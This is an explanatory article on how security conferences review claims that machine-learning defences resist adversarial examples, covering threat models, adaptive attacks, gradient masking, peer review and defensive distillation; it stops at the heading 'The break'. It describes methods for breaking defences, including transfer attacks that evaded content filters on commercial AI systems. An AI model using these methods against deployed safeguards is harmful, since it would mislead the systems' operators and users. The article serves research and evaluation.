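# How security conferences judge claims that a machine-learning defence is robust

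## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning systems under attack. Some attacks are mathematical. Others are crude, such as when spammers reword a message until the filter lets it through, or when a man in New Jersey, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service (NIST 2025). A defence is a method meant to keep a system working correctly, or its data private, when someone attacks it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but the record is poor. NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its guide to the field a history of defences that their designers tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

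Most of these defences first appear at conferences, where computer scientists publish much of the research that other fields would publish in journals. A program committee of researchers reads the submissions and decides which to accept. The main security venues are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, listed these four in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), where he offered dinner to anyone who broke a newly accepted defence before he did. He left out machine-learning conferences such as ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS because they accept too many. Those conferences each take thousands of papers a year, nearly all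 about learning systems. The security conferences take hundreds, on everything from cryptography to network protocols, so the reviewers of a paper on image classifiers may know much more about attackers than about image classifiers. Both kinds of venue have accepted defences that were later broken. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number from top machine-learning venues at over 50.

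### The parts of a claim

A simple example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. Each image is 28 pixels by 28, and each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier gives each image one of ten labels. If it labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly when nobody interferes, its clean accuracy is 99%. Image classifiers are the most clearly defined case in the field. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, that the attacker's goal, the limits on the attacker and the measure of success are all easy to state for image classifiers, which is no longer true for language models. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

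An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Let x be an image of a 7, y its true label and f the classifier. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where D measures the distance between two images and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed. A common choice for D is the max-norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. On MNIST the usual budget is 0.3, so the attacker may brighten a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or darken a white one from 1 to 0.7, and may change every pixel by up to that amount at once. A person still sees a 7. Carlini shows one such 7 that a simple classifier classifies as a 0.

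The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can test the claim properly. No defence survives an attacker with no limits, who could rewrite the model's weights or redraw the 7 as a 1. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.

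With the threat model fixed, a claim becomes a number. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for *every* x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Carlini and colleagues write the same idea as an average worst-case loss, E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget. If the loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is one minus that average. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, but authors differ on which images they count. If an attack leaves 9,400 of the 10,000 digits correctly labelled, robust accuracy is 94%. The attack has flipped 500 of the 9,900 images the model had labelled correctly before it, a success rate of about 5.1%. An author who also counts the 100 original mistakes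 as successes will report 600 of 10,000, or 6%.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete robustness claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the model. If any of these terms is missing, it is unclear what would refute the claim.

### Why a test can refute a claim and never confirm it

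Robust accuracy is hard to measure because its definition covers every permitted version of an image. If a pixel has 256 brightness levels, it can take at least 77 values within a budget of 0.3, so a 784-pixel image of a 7 has at least 77^784 permitted versions, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Testers can't check them all, so they run an attack, which is a search procedure, and count the images for which it finds no adversarial example. The attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

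Random sampling can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it at once. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Athalye and colleagues likewise note that an attacker needs only one way past the defence.

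This point predates machine learning and applies to security in general. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure, so a counterexample could always overturn a claim that some protection is sufficient. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, connect this to the old problem of induction, in which no number of white swans rules out a black one. Some defences, including PixelDP, avoid the problem through mathematical proof, but only under the proof's assumptions.

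An attack refutes a claim of 90% robust accuracy if it fools the classifier on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 test images while keeping within the stated budget on each. A single misread digit is not enough, because 90% accuracy already allows for errors on one image in ten. Carlini and colleagues insist that the attack stay within the budget. An attack that exceeds it may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not count as a break, because the designers never claimed to withstand it.

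### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and what the attacker knows

If experiments can refute a robustness claim but cannot prove it, their value depends on how hard the experimenter tried to break the defence. A fixed attack is a ready-made procedure that testers run on any defence, using the attack's standard settings. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must build the attack after the designers have completely specified the defence, and may start again if the designers then change it.

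The gap between the two can be very large. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which feeds a model noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The rows below differ only in the attack used.

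| Attack on the same defence | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of fixed attacks | 61.8% |
| A plain search with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The search run on a copy with a simpler final step, and its results tried on the real model | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and other tuning | 11.3% |

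Taking the better of two such attacks on each image brought the figure to 10.9%. The test used only 100 images, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but a fall of 50 points is meaningful. Zhang and colleagues stress that they needed only known techniques, applied patiently.

Zhang and colleagues also had to correct the first version of their report after Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug that let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Claimed breaks can be wrong too, but they are much easier to check than claims of robustness, because the attacker hands over the altered images and anyone can measure the changes and run the classifier. Zhang and colleagues now recommend doing this with a separate program that only reads and checks the saved images.

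What an adaptive attacker can do depends on their access to the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design without its weights. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that designers should assume the enemy knows the method and keep secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key. This is their answer to designers who object that real attackers have less access.

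Attackers often need only black-box access, because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a method from 2016 to build altered images on publicly available models. They then showed the images to commercial systems whose workings they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests of causing false identifications and evading content filters, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six systems.

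### Gradient masking

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use gradients. Suppose the digit classifier computes a score that is positive when it reads the image correctly as a 7 and negative when it does not. For each pixel, the attacker works out how much brightening it slightly would raise or lower the score. The list of these values is the gradient. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, brings any pixel that has gone outside the budget back within it, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

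Following the slope works well because tiny effects add up. If each of the 784 pixels shifts the score by 0.01 per unit of brightness, moving every pixel by 0.3 in its harmful direction shifts the score by about 2.35. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.08.

Suppose the image is a single pixel with value 0.40, and the score is 1.3 − 2 × (pixel value). The score is then 0.50, and the classifier is correct. The slope is −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the score, and the attacker brightens it in steps of 0.1. After three steps the pixel is at 0.70, the most the budget of 0.3 allows, and the score is −0.10, so the classifier gets the image wrong.

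Next add a defence that rounds the pixel to one decimal place before the model sees it.

| Pixel value | Score without rounding | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Only the second row differs, and that difference stops the attack. Nudging the pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing after rounding, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. It stays at 0.40 and fails, even though the adversarial example at 0.70 still exists. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in models that store their numbers coarsely to save memory. Because a rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, the models' apparent resistance is false security.

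Gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), means that a defence hides the slope that attack algorithms follow, so attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Rounding is one way to do this. Athalye and colleagues also describe defences that add randomness, so that the slope differs each time it is computed, and defences that run so many steps of computation that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows enormously.

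An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. One way is to treat the rounding step as leaving the pixel unchanged when computing the slope, but to apply the real step when computing the score. In the example, the slope is then −2 again and the pixel climbs to 0.70 as before. Athalye and colleagues used this method against a published defence that reduced the number of brightness levels in each image. Another way is to train a smooth substitute model, find adversarial examples for it and use them against the defended model. Carlini found a rounding step in one version of Sabre, a defence from IEEE S&P 2024. He reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that this version's apparent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 0% once the attack ignored the rounding.

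Masking leaves signs in test results. An attacker with an unlimited budget may change every pixel by any amount, and so can replace the whole image, which means a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. In tests on ballot-reading classifiers, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) records an attack that left 16% of the images correctly classified under such a budget, a sign that the attack was failing and the model was not really robust. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes all five checks and still owes its apparent robustness mainly to masking.

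### The solid-grey bound

Some robustness claims can be shown false without running an attack. One example would be a claim that the digit classifier described earlier is robust at a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The attacker can therefore turn any image in the collection into the same solid grey square without exceeding the budget. This is impossible at 0.3, because a black pixel can get no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7.

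If an attacker can replace every test image with the same grey square, a digit classifier's robust accuracy on a balanced test set is at most 10%, however the model works or was trained. If it labels the square 3, for example, then out of 10,000 images it is right on the 1,000 that really are 3s and wrong on the other 9,000. Guessing at random does not help. If the classifier answers each digit k with probability p_k, its expected accuracy is the sum of p_k × 0.1 over the ten digits, which is again 0.1. (MNIST's test set is slightly uneven, with 1,135 ones, so a classifier that answers 1 could reach 11.35%.) The attacker needs no access to the model or its gradients, so gradient masking does not prevent the attack.

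The argument depends on the classifier having to choose a label. A defence that can refuse suspicious inputs could refuse the grey square, and its designers would then have to say whether a refusal counts as a correct answer.

Carlini and colleagues included the bound in their 2019 advice for authors and reviewers. Five years later, Carlini applied it to the Sabre paper, where a figure shows over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. A reader can tell from that figure and the definition of the budget alone that the evaluation contains a mistake. The bound doesn't determine how the defence would perform at 0.3, but a test that produces an impossible result at 0.5 is poor evidence of how the defence performs at any smaller budget.

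## What conference reviewers are asked to check

The Sabre paper went through review at IEEE S&P with that figure intact. The conference has no written rule requiring reviewers to compare an attack's results with its perturbation budget. Security conferences' rules mostly cover scope, anonymity, ethics, length and deadlines, and reviewers decide for themselves whether the evidence for a defence is good enough.

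### From submission to decision

The conferences follow much the same sequence, and USENIX publishes a date for each step. For the first of its two 2027 cycles, authors had to submit by 25 August 2026. Early rejections are scheduled for 6 October, authors' replies to reviewers for 5 to 12 November, and decisions for 3 December, 100 days after the submission deadline. Final papers are due on 14 January 2027.

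Conference chairs can reject a paper before anyone reviews it. At USENIX Security, they may do so for any reason they think necessary, including a poor fit with the conference, low quality or invented references. The 2024 chairs rejected 100 papers for breaking the submission rules, leaving 2,176, according to their message in the proceedings (USENIX, 2024). The 2025 chairs rejected 350 of 2,385, or 14.7%. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes this figure from the chairs' message. IEEE S&P may also reject papers before a full review if they have no clear application to security or privacy. A paper on a defence for an image classifier easily passes these checks if it describes an attacker and follows the template.

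The remaining papers go to reviewers who do not know the authors' names. At USENIX in 2024, a paper did not advance if neither of its first two reviewers supported it. In 2026, NDSS rejected papers after two clearly negative reviews, as its program chairs explain in the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026). Most papers that reached the second round at NDSS got four or more reviews.

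Both IEEE S&P and USENIX allow 13 pages of main text and do not require reviewers to read the appendices. If the designers of a defence put the settings of their attack, such as the number of steps, in an appendix, it's possible that no reviewer will read them.

In the second round, authors can write a rebuttal to answer the reviewers' questions. IEEE S&P has two forms of rebuttal for 2027, and the committee picks one for each paper. Reviewers may ask for new material in the interactive form, but authors may not add any in the non-interactive form. Authors who send unrequested new material face immediate rejection, so they can add results from a stronger attack at this stage only if a reviewer asks for them.

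IEEE S&P accepts or rejects a paper as it stands. USENIX can also accept a paper on the condition that a shepherd confirms the authors have made the changes the reviewers wanted. The changes must be very unlikely to lower the reviewers' opinion of the paper, such as clarifications or a discussion of limitations. A new adaptive attack doesn't qualify, because it might reduce a defence's robust accuracy to zero. USENIX reviewers could previously ask for one through a major revision, in which authors did substantial new work and resubmitted the paper to the same reviewers. USENIX dropped major revisions with its 2026 edition and now allows about two weeks for shepherding.

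NDSS still allows major revisions, so a reviewer can make acceptance depend on a new experiment. Of the 265 papers in its 2026 programme, 142 were accepted after a major revision, which each paper's reviewers all reassessed. The Internet Society, which hosts NDSS, states in the proceedings that including a paper does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

ACM CCS divides its committee by subject. Its *Program Committee* page for 2026 lists a track for the security and privacy of machine learning with its own chairs, which should make a defence paper more likely to reach people who know how to attack such defences.

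The acceptance rates below cover three recent conferences. The IEEE S&P figures come from *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by mohannadcse, a member of that year's committee. The other figures come from the chairs.

| Conference | Papers reviewed | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 1,995 | 253 | 12.7% |
| NDSS 2026 | 1,481 | 265 | 17.9% |
| USENIX Security '24 | 2,176 | 382, with 35 more still under revision | 17.6% to 19.1% |

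Reviewers have a heavy workload. The 356 members of the 2024 USENIX committee wrote 6,688 reviews, about 19 per member and three per paper. NDSS had 274 members in 2026, who each wrote up to 10 reviews in the summer cycle and up to 12 in the fall. The IEEE S&P blogger reviewed 20 papers, seven in the first round of each cycle and three in the second. If the first round lasted six weeks, as it currently does at USENIX, a reviewer with seven papers would have six days for each, on top of their normal job. In that time, a reviewer might manage an adaptive attack on one simple defence, but is unlikely to manage one on every defence assigned to them.

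Conferences give the audience little time to find what reviewers missed. In 2026, USENIX gave award winners and some randomly chosen papers 12-minute talks, and the rest three-minute talks. NDSS made talks optional that year, and 71 of its 265 papers had no talk.

### The threat-model rule and adaptive attacks

USENIX has a separate page of guidance for machine-learning submissions, and its chairs reject papers that fall outside the scope it sets. On that page USENIX tells authors that every paper should provide a threat model with four parts:

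- the attackers the authors have in mind
- the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system that are open to attack, which can include more than the learning algorithm
- the generality of the attack
- the practicality of the attack

Suppose the digit classifier from the previous section reads the amounts on cheques. The attacker is a forger who wants the bank to read a 1 as a 7. The threat surfaces are the paper cheque, the scanner and the classifier. Generality is whether the same trick works at other banks, and practicality is whether pen marks survive scanning. The authors could fill in all four parts without saying whether the forger knows about the defence or how much he may change each pixel. A testable claim needs both facts. They would fit under the description of the attacker, but USENIX does not explicitly ask for them.

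USENIX also wants papers on robustness to include an adversary who deliberately tries to make the system perform badly. Work that mainly makes a model more tolerant of noisy data is out of scope. Testing whether a classifier can read smudged cheques would not qualify, for example, but testing the same classifier against a forger would. The rule does not specify how hard the adversary must try.

Neither USENIX nor IEEE S&P requires an adaptive attack in its written rules. There is no mention of one in the USENIX calls for 2026 and 2027, the machine-learning page, or the IEEE S&P 2027 rules on decisions, rebuttals, meta-reviews and artifacts. The criteria in the calls are much broader. USENIX will judge 2027 submissions on originality, relevance, scientific rigor, correctness and clarity. Rigor was not on the 2026 list. The NDSS chairs name technical quality, novelty and significance.

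A reviewer who thinks a defence has faced only weak attacks can reject the paper for lack of rigor or correctness, and can use the 2019 advice of Carlini and colleagues as a list of what to demand. But a reviewer who is satisfied with a standard package of fixed attacks breaks no rule. One reason not to require more is that these calls also cover cryptography, hardware and web browsers, and can't set a test for every kind of paper. That reason is weaker for the machine-learning page, where one sentence would be enough. A better objection is that authors might comply half-heartedly, since they would be attacking their own work. In the papers that mohannadcse reviewed, many authors similarly treated threat models as a formality.

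### Public meta-reviews

Since 2024, IEEE S&P has published a meta-review with every accepted paper. In fewer than 500 words, it explains why the committee accepted the paper and what concerns remain. The authors may publish a reply, also of fewer than 500 words. IEEE S&P now prints both in the paper's final PDF.

The chairs of IEEE S&P introduced meta-reviews to accept more papers. In *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference*, they complained that reviewers kept asking authors for an unreasonable amount of extra work. In the 2023 edition, then still under way, the committee had been accepting about 1.5% of submissions outright and another 5% subject to revisions. The chairs called the combined 6.5% acceptance rate "simply unacceptable". They expected reviewers to be more willing to accept a paper if they could publish their criticisms of it.

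The chairs give a missing experiment as an example of a weakness that a meta-review might mention. This is a risk for defence papers, because if the missing experiment is an adaptive attack, the robustness claim may have little evidence to support it, yet the committee can still accept the paper and note the gap in a sentence. However, readers can now see that sentence, whereas ordinary reviews are confidential.

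When the committee accepts a paper, its authors see a draft of the meta-review and can have a concern removed by addressing it. Under the 2024 rules of IEEE S&P, they had a full review cycle for this, and authors from the last cycle could move their paper to the next year's proceedings. For 2027, they have only until the final version is due, within a month of acceptance. A month is enough for rewriting and some experiments, but tight for attacking a defence that takes days to train. A shepherd decides whether the revision is good enough. If a meta-review contains nothing about weak attacks, a reader can't tell whether the authors fixed the problem or no reviewer noticed it.

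The 2026 acceptance rate of 12.7% is about twice the 6.5% that the chairs complained of. The increase does not show that meta-reviews changed reviewers' minds, because the 6.5% excludes papers that the committee accepted later, after major revisions.

### Code, data and badges

Artifacts are the code, data, trained models and other materials that a paper's results depend on. Since its 2026 edition, USENIX has required authors to submit their artifacts with the paper or explain in an appendix why they can't. For 2027, authors get three extra days and can't change the files after that. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to submit artifacts but does not require it.

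If a defence paper's artifacts include the trained model, a reviewer can run a new attack on it before deciding on the paper. USENIX expects reviewers to use artifacts in their evaluation, but it does not tell them to run the code or write an attack.

After a paper is accepted, at least two members of a separate committee evaluate each artifact. Authors choose which of three badges to apply for. The definitions below are from IEEE S&P for 2026, and the counts come from the chairs of NDSS and USENIX, which award badges with the same names.

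| Badge | What the evaluators confirm | NDSS 2026 (265 papers) | USENIX Security '24 (417 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can get the files from a permanent public archive | 112 | 141 |
| Functional | The files match what the paper describes and work on other people's machines | 97 | 126 |
| Reproduced | The evaluators can use the files to obtain the paper's main results, within a tolerance | 70 | 98 |

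About a quarter of the papers at each conference received the Reproduced badge. Most of the others were never submitted for any badge, so readers can infer little about a paper from the lack of one.

In 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on the availability check. Evaluators compare the public files with those submitted for review, and under USENIX's *Submission instructions* a paper that fails loses its place in the conference. The Functional and Reproduced badges are still optional. In the first 2026 cycle, the evaluators announced them on 11 March, after final papers were due on 15 January. A failed reproduction could prevent a paper from getting a badge but could not keep it out of the conference.

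### How a wrong number earns a badge

For the Reproduced badge, evaluators run the authors' code and check whether it produces the paper's reported results. If a bug in the attack code made those results wrong, rerunning the code will reproduce the error.

Suppose the designers of the digit classifier claim 98% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, with pixels between 0 and 1. But their attack program loads the images with pixels between 0 and 255, as image files usually store them, and the designers forget to convert the budget. The attack then changes each pixel by at most 0.3 out of 255, or about 0.0012 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the previous section's example, this would shrink the shift in the classifier's score from about 2.35 to about 0.009. The attack therefore almost never fools the classifier, and the program reports 98% robust accuracy.

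Two evaluators download the program, run it on their own machines and get 97.9%. That is well within the tolerance, so the paper gets its badge. But the same attack might leave only 5% of the images correctly classified once someone corrects the budget.

IEEE S&P says the goal of the badge is for evaluators to validate the paper's main claims by generating the results independently. The evaluators run the experiment themselves, but they still use the attack that the authors wrote. This works well for a claim about speed, because running the program again measures what the authors claim. A robustness claim also covers every other attack within the budget, and rerunning the authors' attack doesn't test those. The authors also choose what the evaluators try to reproduce, because USENIX asks them to write an appendix listing the paper's major claims and the steps for checking each.

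The conference also allows scaled-down versions of long experiments. Testing 500 images instead of 10,000 does little harm, because the attack on each image is as strong as before. Cutting the attack from 500 steps to 20 weakens it, so robust accuracy stays the same or rises, and the evaluators may take this as confirmation of the paper's claim.

Two checks from the previous section would expose the scaling bug. Measuring the saved images would show a largest change of 0.0012 instead of 0.3, and raising the budget to 1 would leave accuracy close to 98% instead of reducing it to zero. Anyone with the code and the model can run both checks in minutes, so the Available badge may help more in testing a defence than the Reproduced badge.

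### What reviewers say they look for

Because the written criteria are so broad, a lot depends on what reviewers look for in a paper. Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues asked reviewers about this in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022). Of the 585 people who had served on the committees of the top security conferences between 2015 and 2019, 313 had served at least twice. The researchers invited 70 of these at random and interviewed 21, 12 of whom had chaired a committee. The interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020 and averaged 45 minutes. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, revising the definitions of the themes until they agreed almost perfectly on how to sort them.

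Of the 21 reviewers asked which criteria they use, 19 mentioned novelty, which a defence can have even if it does not work. Nine mentioned correctness, seven a self-contained evaluation, and six good writing. Only two mentioned whether a paper's contributions support its claims. One reviewer who mentioned correctness said that nothing else in a paper matters if it is wrong. The question was open-ended, so reviewers who did not mention correctness may still check it.

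The reviewers were more specific about reasons to reject a paper, naming 52 of them compared with 16 criteria for judging one. Several reasons apply directly to defences, such as leaving out the attack model, running too few experiments, testing under conditions that suit the authors, and making unsupported claims. The list does not include the lack of an attack designed for the particular defence. The interviewers asked about security papers in general, though, and only two of the 21 reviewers listed machine learning or AI security among their research interests, so specialists might well have mentioned it.

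Reviewers also get papers from outside their field. Four told Soneji and colleagues that they often give only a high-level judgement on such papers because they don't have time to learn the latest work. Eighteen of the 21 reviewers had handed reviews to someone else in some form, often to a doctoral student or a specialist, although ten said they do not submit these reviews unsupervised. An expert's presence on the committee therefore doesn't guarantee that the expert read a given paper closely.

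The more recent account by mohannadcse is about a different sort of paper. Most of the 20 submissions used AI, particularly language models, to find unknown vulnerabilities, many of them real. The committee rejected 18, almost always, he writes, because they did not set their findings within a clear research question, a defined threat model and a method that others could examine. One of the two accepted papers had similar faults but described vulnerabilities so serious that the committee took it anyway. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that at least some reviewers reject papers over a poorly defined threat model. Attack papers also have an advantage in review, because researchers can demonstrate that an attack works but have no equivalent demonstration for a defence.

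### How far reviewers agree

Six of the reviewers in the interview study complained that decisions on borderline papers are close to random. They thought committees agree on very strong and very weak papers, but that the outcome for the rest depends on who reviews the paper and whether someone argues for it. One former chair worried that people could no longer treat acceptance at a selective conference as a sign of quality. These are impressions, since Soneji and colleagues did not measure agreement among reviewers.

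*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measures agreement between reviewers outside security, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer ranked the two the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the pairs must have been close in quality, which makes agreement harder, and the figure does not cover reviewers' conclusions after discussing a paper with each other.

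A second measurement comes from the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, where a shadow committee of reviewers in training judged papers that the real committee was also judging. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (2026) gives both sets of decisions for 116 papers. The real committee accepted nine papers and the trainees wanted to accept 16, but only two papers were in both groups. Picking 16 papers at random would have matched about 1.2 of the nine on average. The paper credits the trainees with reliably spotting weak submissions, because they rejected 68% of the papers that the real committee rejected. But they rejected 66% of all the papers, including six of the nine that the real committee accepted, so the 68% is hardly better than chance. Nine accepted papers is a very small sample, and trainees may agree less with a committee than experienced reviewers would, but these results give no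 reason to think that two groups of reviewers will pick out the same good papers.

Such disagreement helps authors who keep resubmitting. If a borderline paper has a 15% chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, submitting it to four conferences gives it a 48% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.85⁴). Several reviewers in the interview study said that authors resubmit papers almost unchanged until they get lucky. IEEE S&P makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper, and USENIX bars papers rejected in its first 2027 cycle from the second, but neither rule stops authors from submitting to another conference in the meantime.

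Conferences have tried different ways of handling papers that were rejected elsewhere. In 2024 USENIX had authors include their earlier reviews, which the new reviewers saw only after writing their own. IEEE S&P dropped that requirement the same year because its chairs doubted that anyone read the old reviews. The chairs also told reviewers not to take papers they had already rejected elsewhere, so that nobody could keep blocking a competitor's work. A reviewer who had rejected a defence at another conference because the attacks used to test it were weak would therefore not review it at IEEE S&P, and the new reviewers would have to find the problem themselves.

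## Defensive distillation and the rise of the adaptive-attack standard

Researchers began to demand adaptive attacks after a series of public failures. The first prominent failure involved a defence presented at IEEE S&P 2016. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that needed no change to a network's design. On MNIST it cut the success rate of a strong attack from 95.89% to 0.45%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.3 points.

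### How defensive distillation works

A neural network that reads digits first computes ten scores, one per digit, which researchers call logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z₀ to z₉ into probabilities:

probability of digit i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + … + e^(z₉/T))

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose an image of a 7 has a logit of 3 for the digit 7 and 0 for the digit 1, and the other digits are too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1, the network gives the 7 a probability of 95.3%. At a temperature of 100, that probability falls to 50.7%.

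Distillation was already a known way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and followed four steps:

1. Train a first network on the images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the training images through this network and save the probabilities it gives. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
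3. Train a second network on the same images at the same temperature, using the saved probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a label of "certainly a 7" pushes a network towards overconfidence, while probabilities also teach it that some 7s look like 1s. A second network trained on the first network's probabilities should therefore respond more smoothly to small changes in an image. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature reduces the slope of the softmax. They expected this lower sensitivity to stay in the network's weights after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

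Papernot and his colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which he had helped to design. The attack uses gradients to pick the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, sets them to full brightness, and repeats until the label changes or it has altered 112 of the 784 pixels. They tried to turn 100 images from each collection into each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

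| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

IEEE S&P did not publish meta-reviews in 2016, so the committee's reasons for accepting the paper are unknown. The paper's experimental evidence of robustness came from this one attack. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other existing attacks might still work. They were more confident about an attacker who knew of the defence, writing that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

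### Why the gradients vanish

The calculation about the slope assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. At a temperature of 100, the logit for the 7 must exceed the next highest by 300, instead of 3, to give the 7 a probability of 95.3%. Training rewards confident correct answers, so the logits grow until they are roughly 100 times larger. The fourth step then removes the division by 100 but leaves the large logits in place. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

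Suppose an ordinary network has a logit lead of 3, and an attacker brightens a group of pixels, cutting that lead by 0.2 for each 0.01 of brightening. In a distilled network with logits exactly 100 times larger, the lead starts at 300 and falls by 20 for each 0.01.

| Brightening | Probability of 7, ordinary network | Probability of 7, distilled network at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
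| 0.10 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 0.14 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 0.16 | 0.450 | 0.000 |
| 0.20 | 0.269 | 0.000 |

Both networks switch from 7 to 1 at the same point, 0.15, so the distilled one is no more robust. But its probability stays almost flat and then drops sharply. At the original image, the ordinary network's probability falls at a rate of 0.90 per unit of brightening, compared with about 10⁻¹²⁷ for the distilled network. The 32-bit numbers these programs use cannot represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

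This is gradient masking, and an attacker can undo it by dividing the distilled network's logits by a temperature of 100 before the softmax. The division cancels out the larger logits, so the slope at the original image is 0.90 again.

With hindsight, the defence paper contained hints of the problem. Papernot and colleagues reported that after distillation at a temperature of 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰, up from 8 before. They took this as a sign of a smoother network. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so a reviewer could have asked whether the gradients were too small to compute accurately.

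The second hint is their measure of robustness, the average share of pixels an attacker must change. On MNIST, distillation raised it from 1.55% to 14.08%, or about 110 pixels, but the attack could change at most 112. The figure therefore probably reflects that limit more than how much change the network could withstand.

### The break

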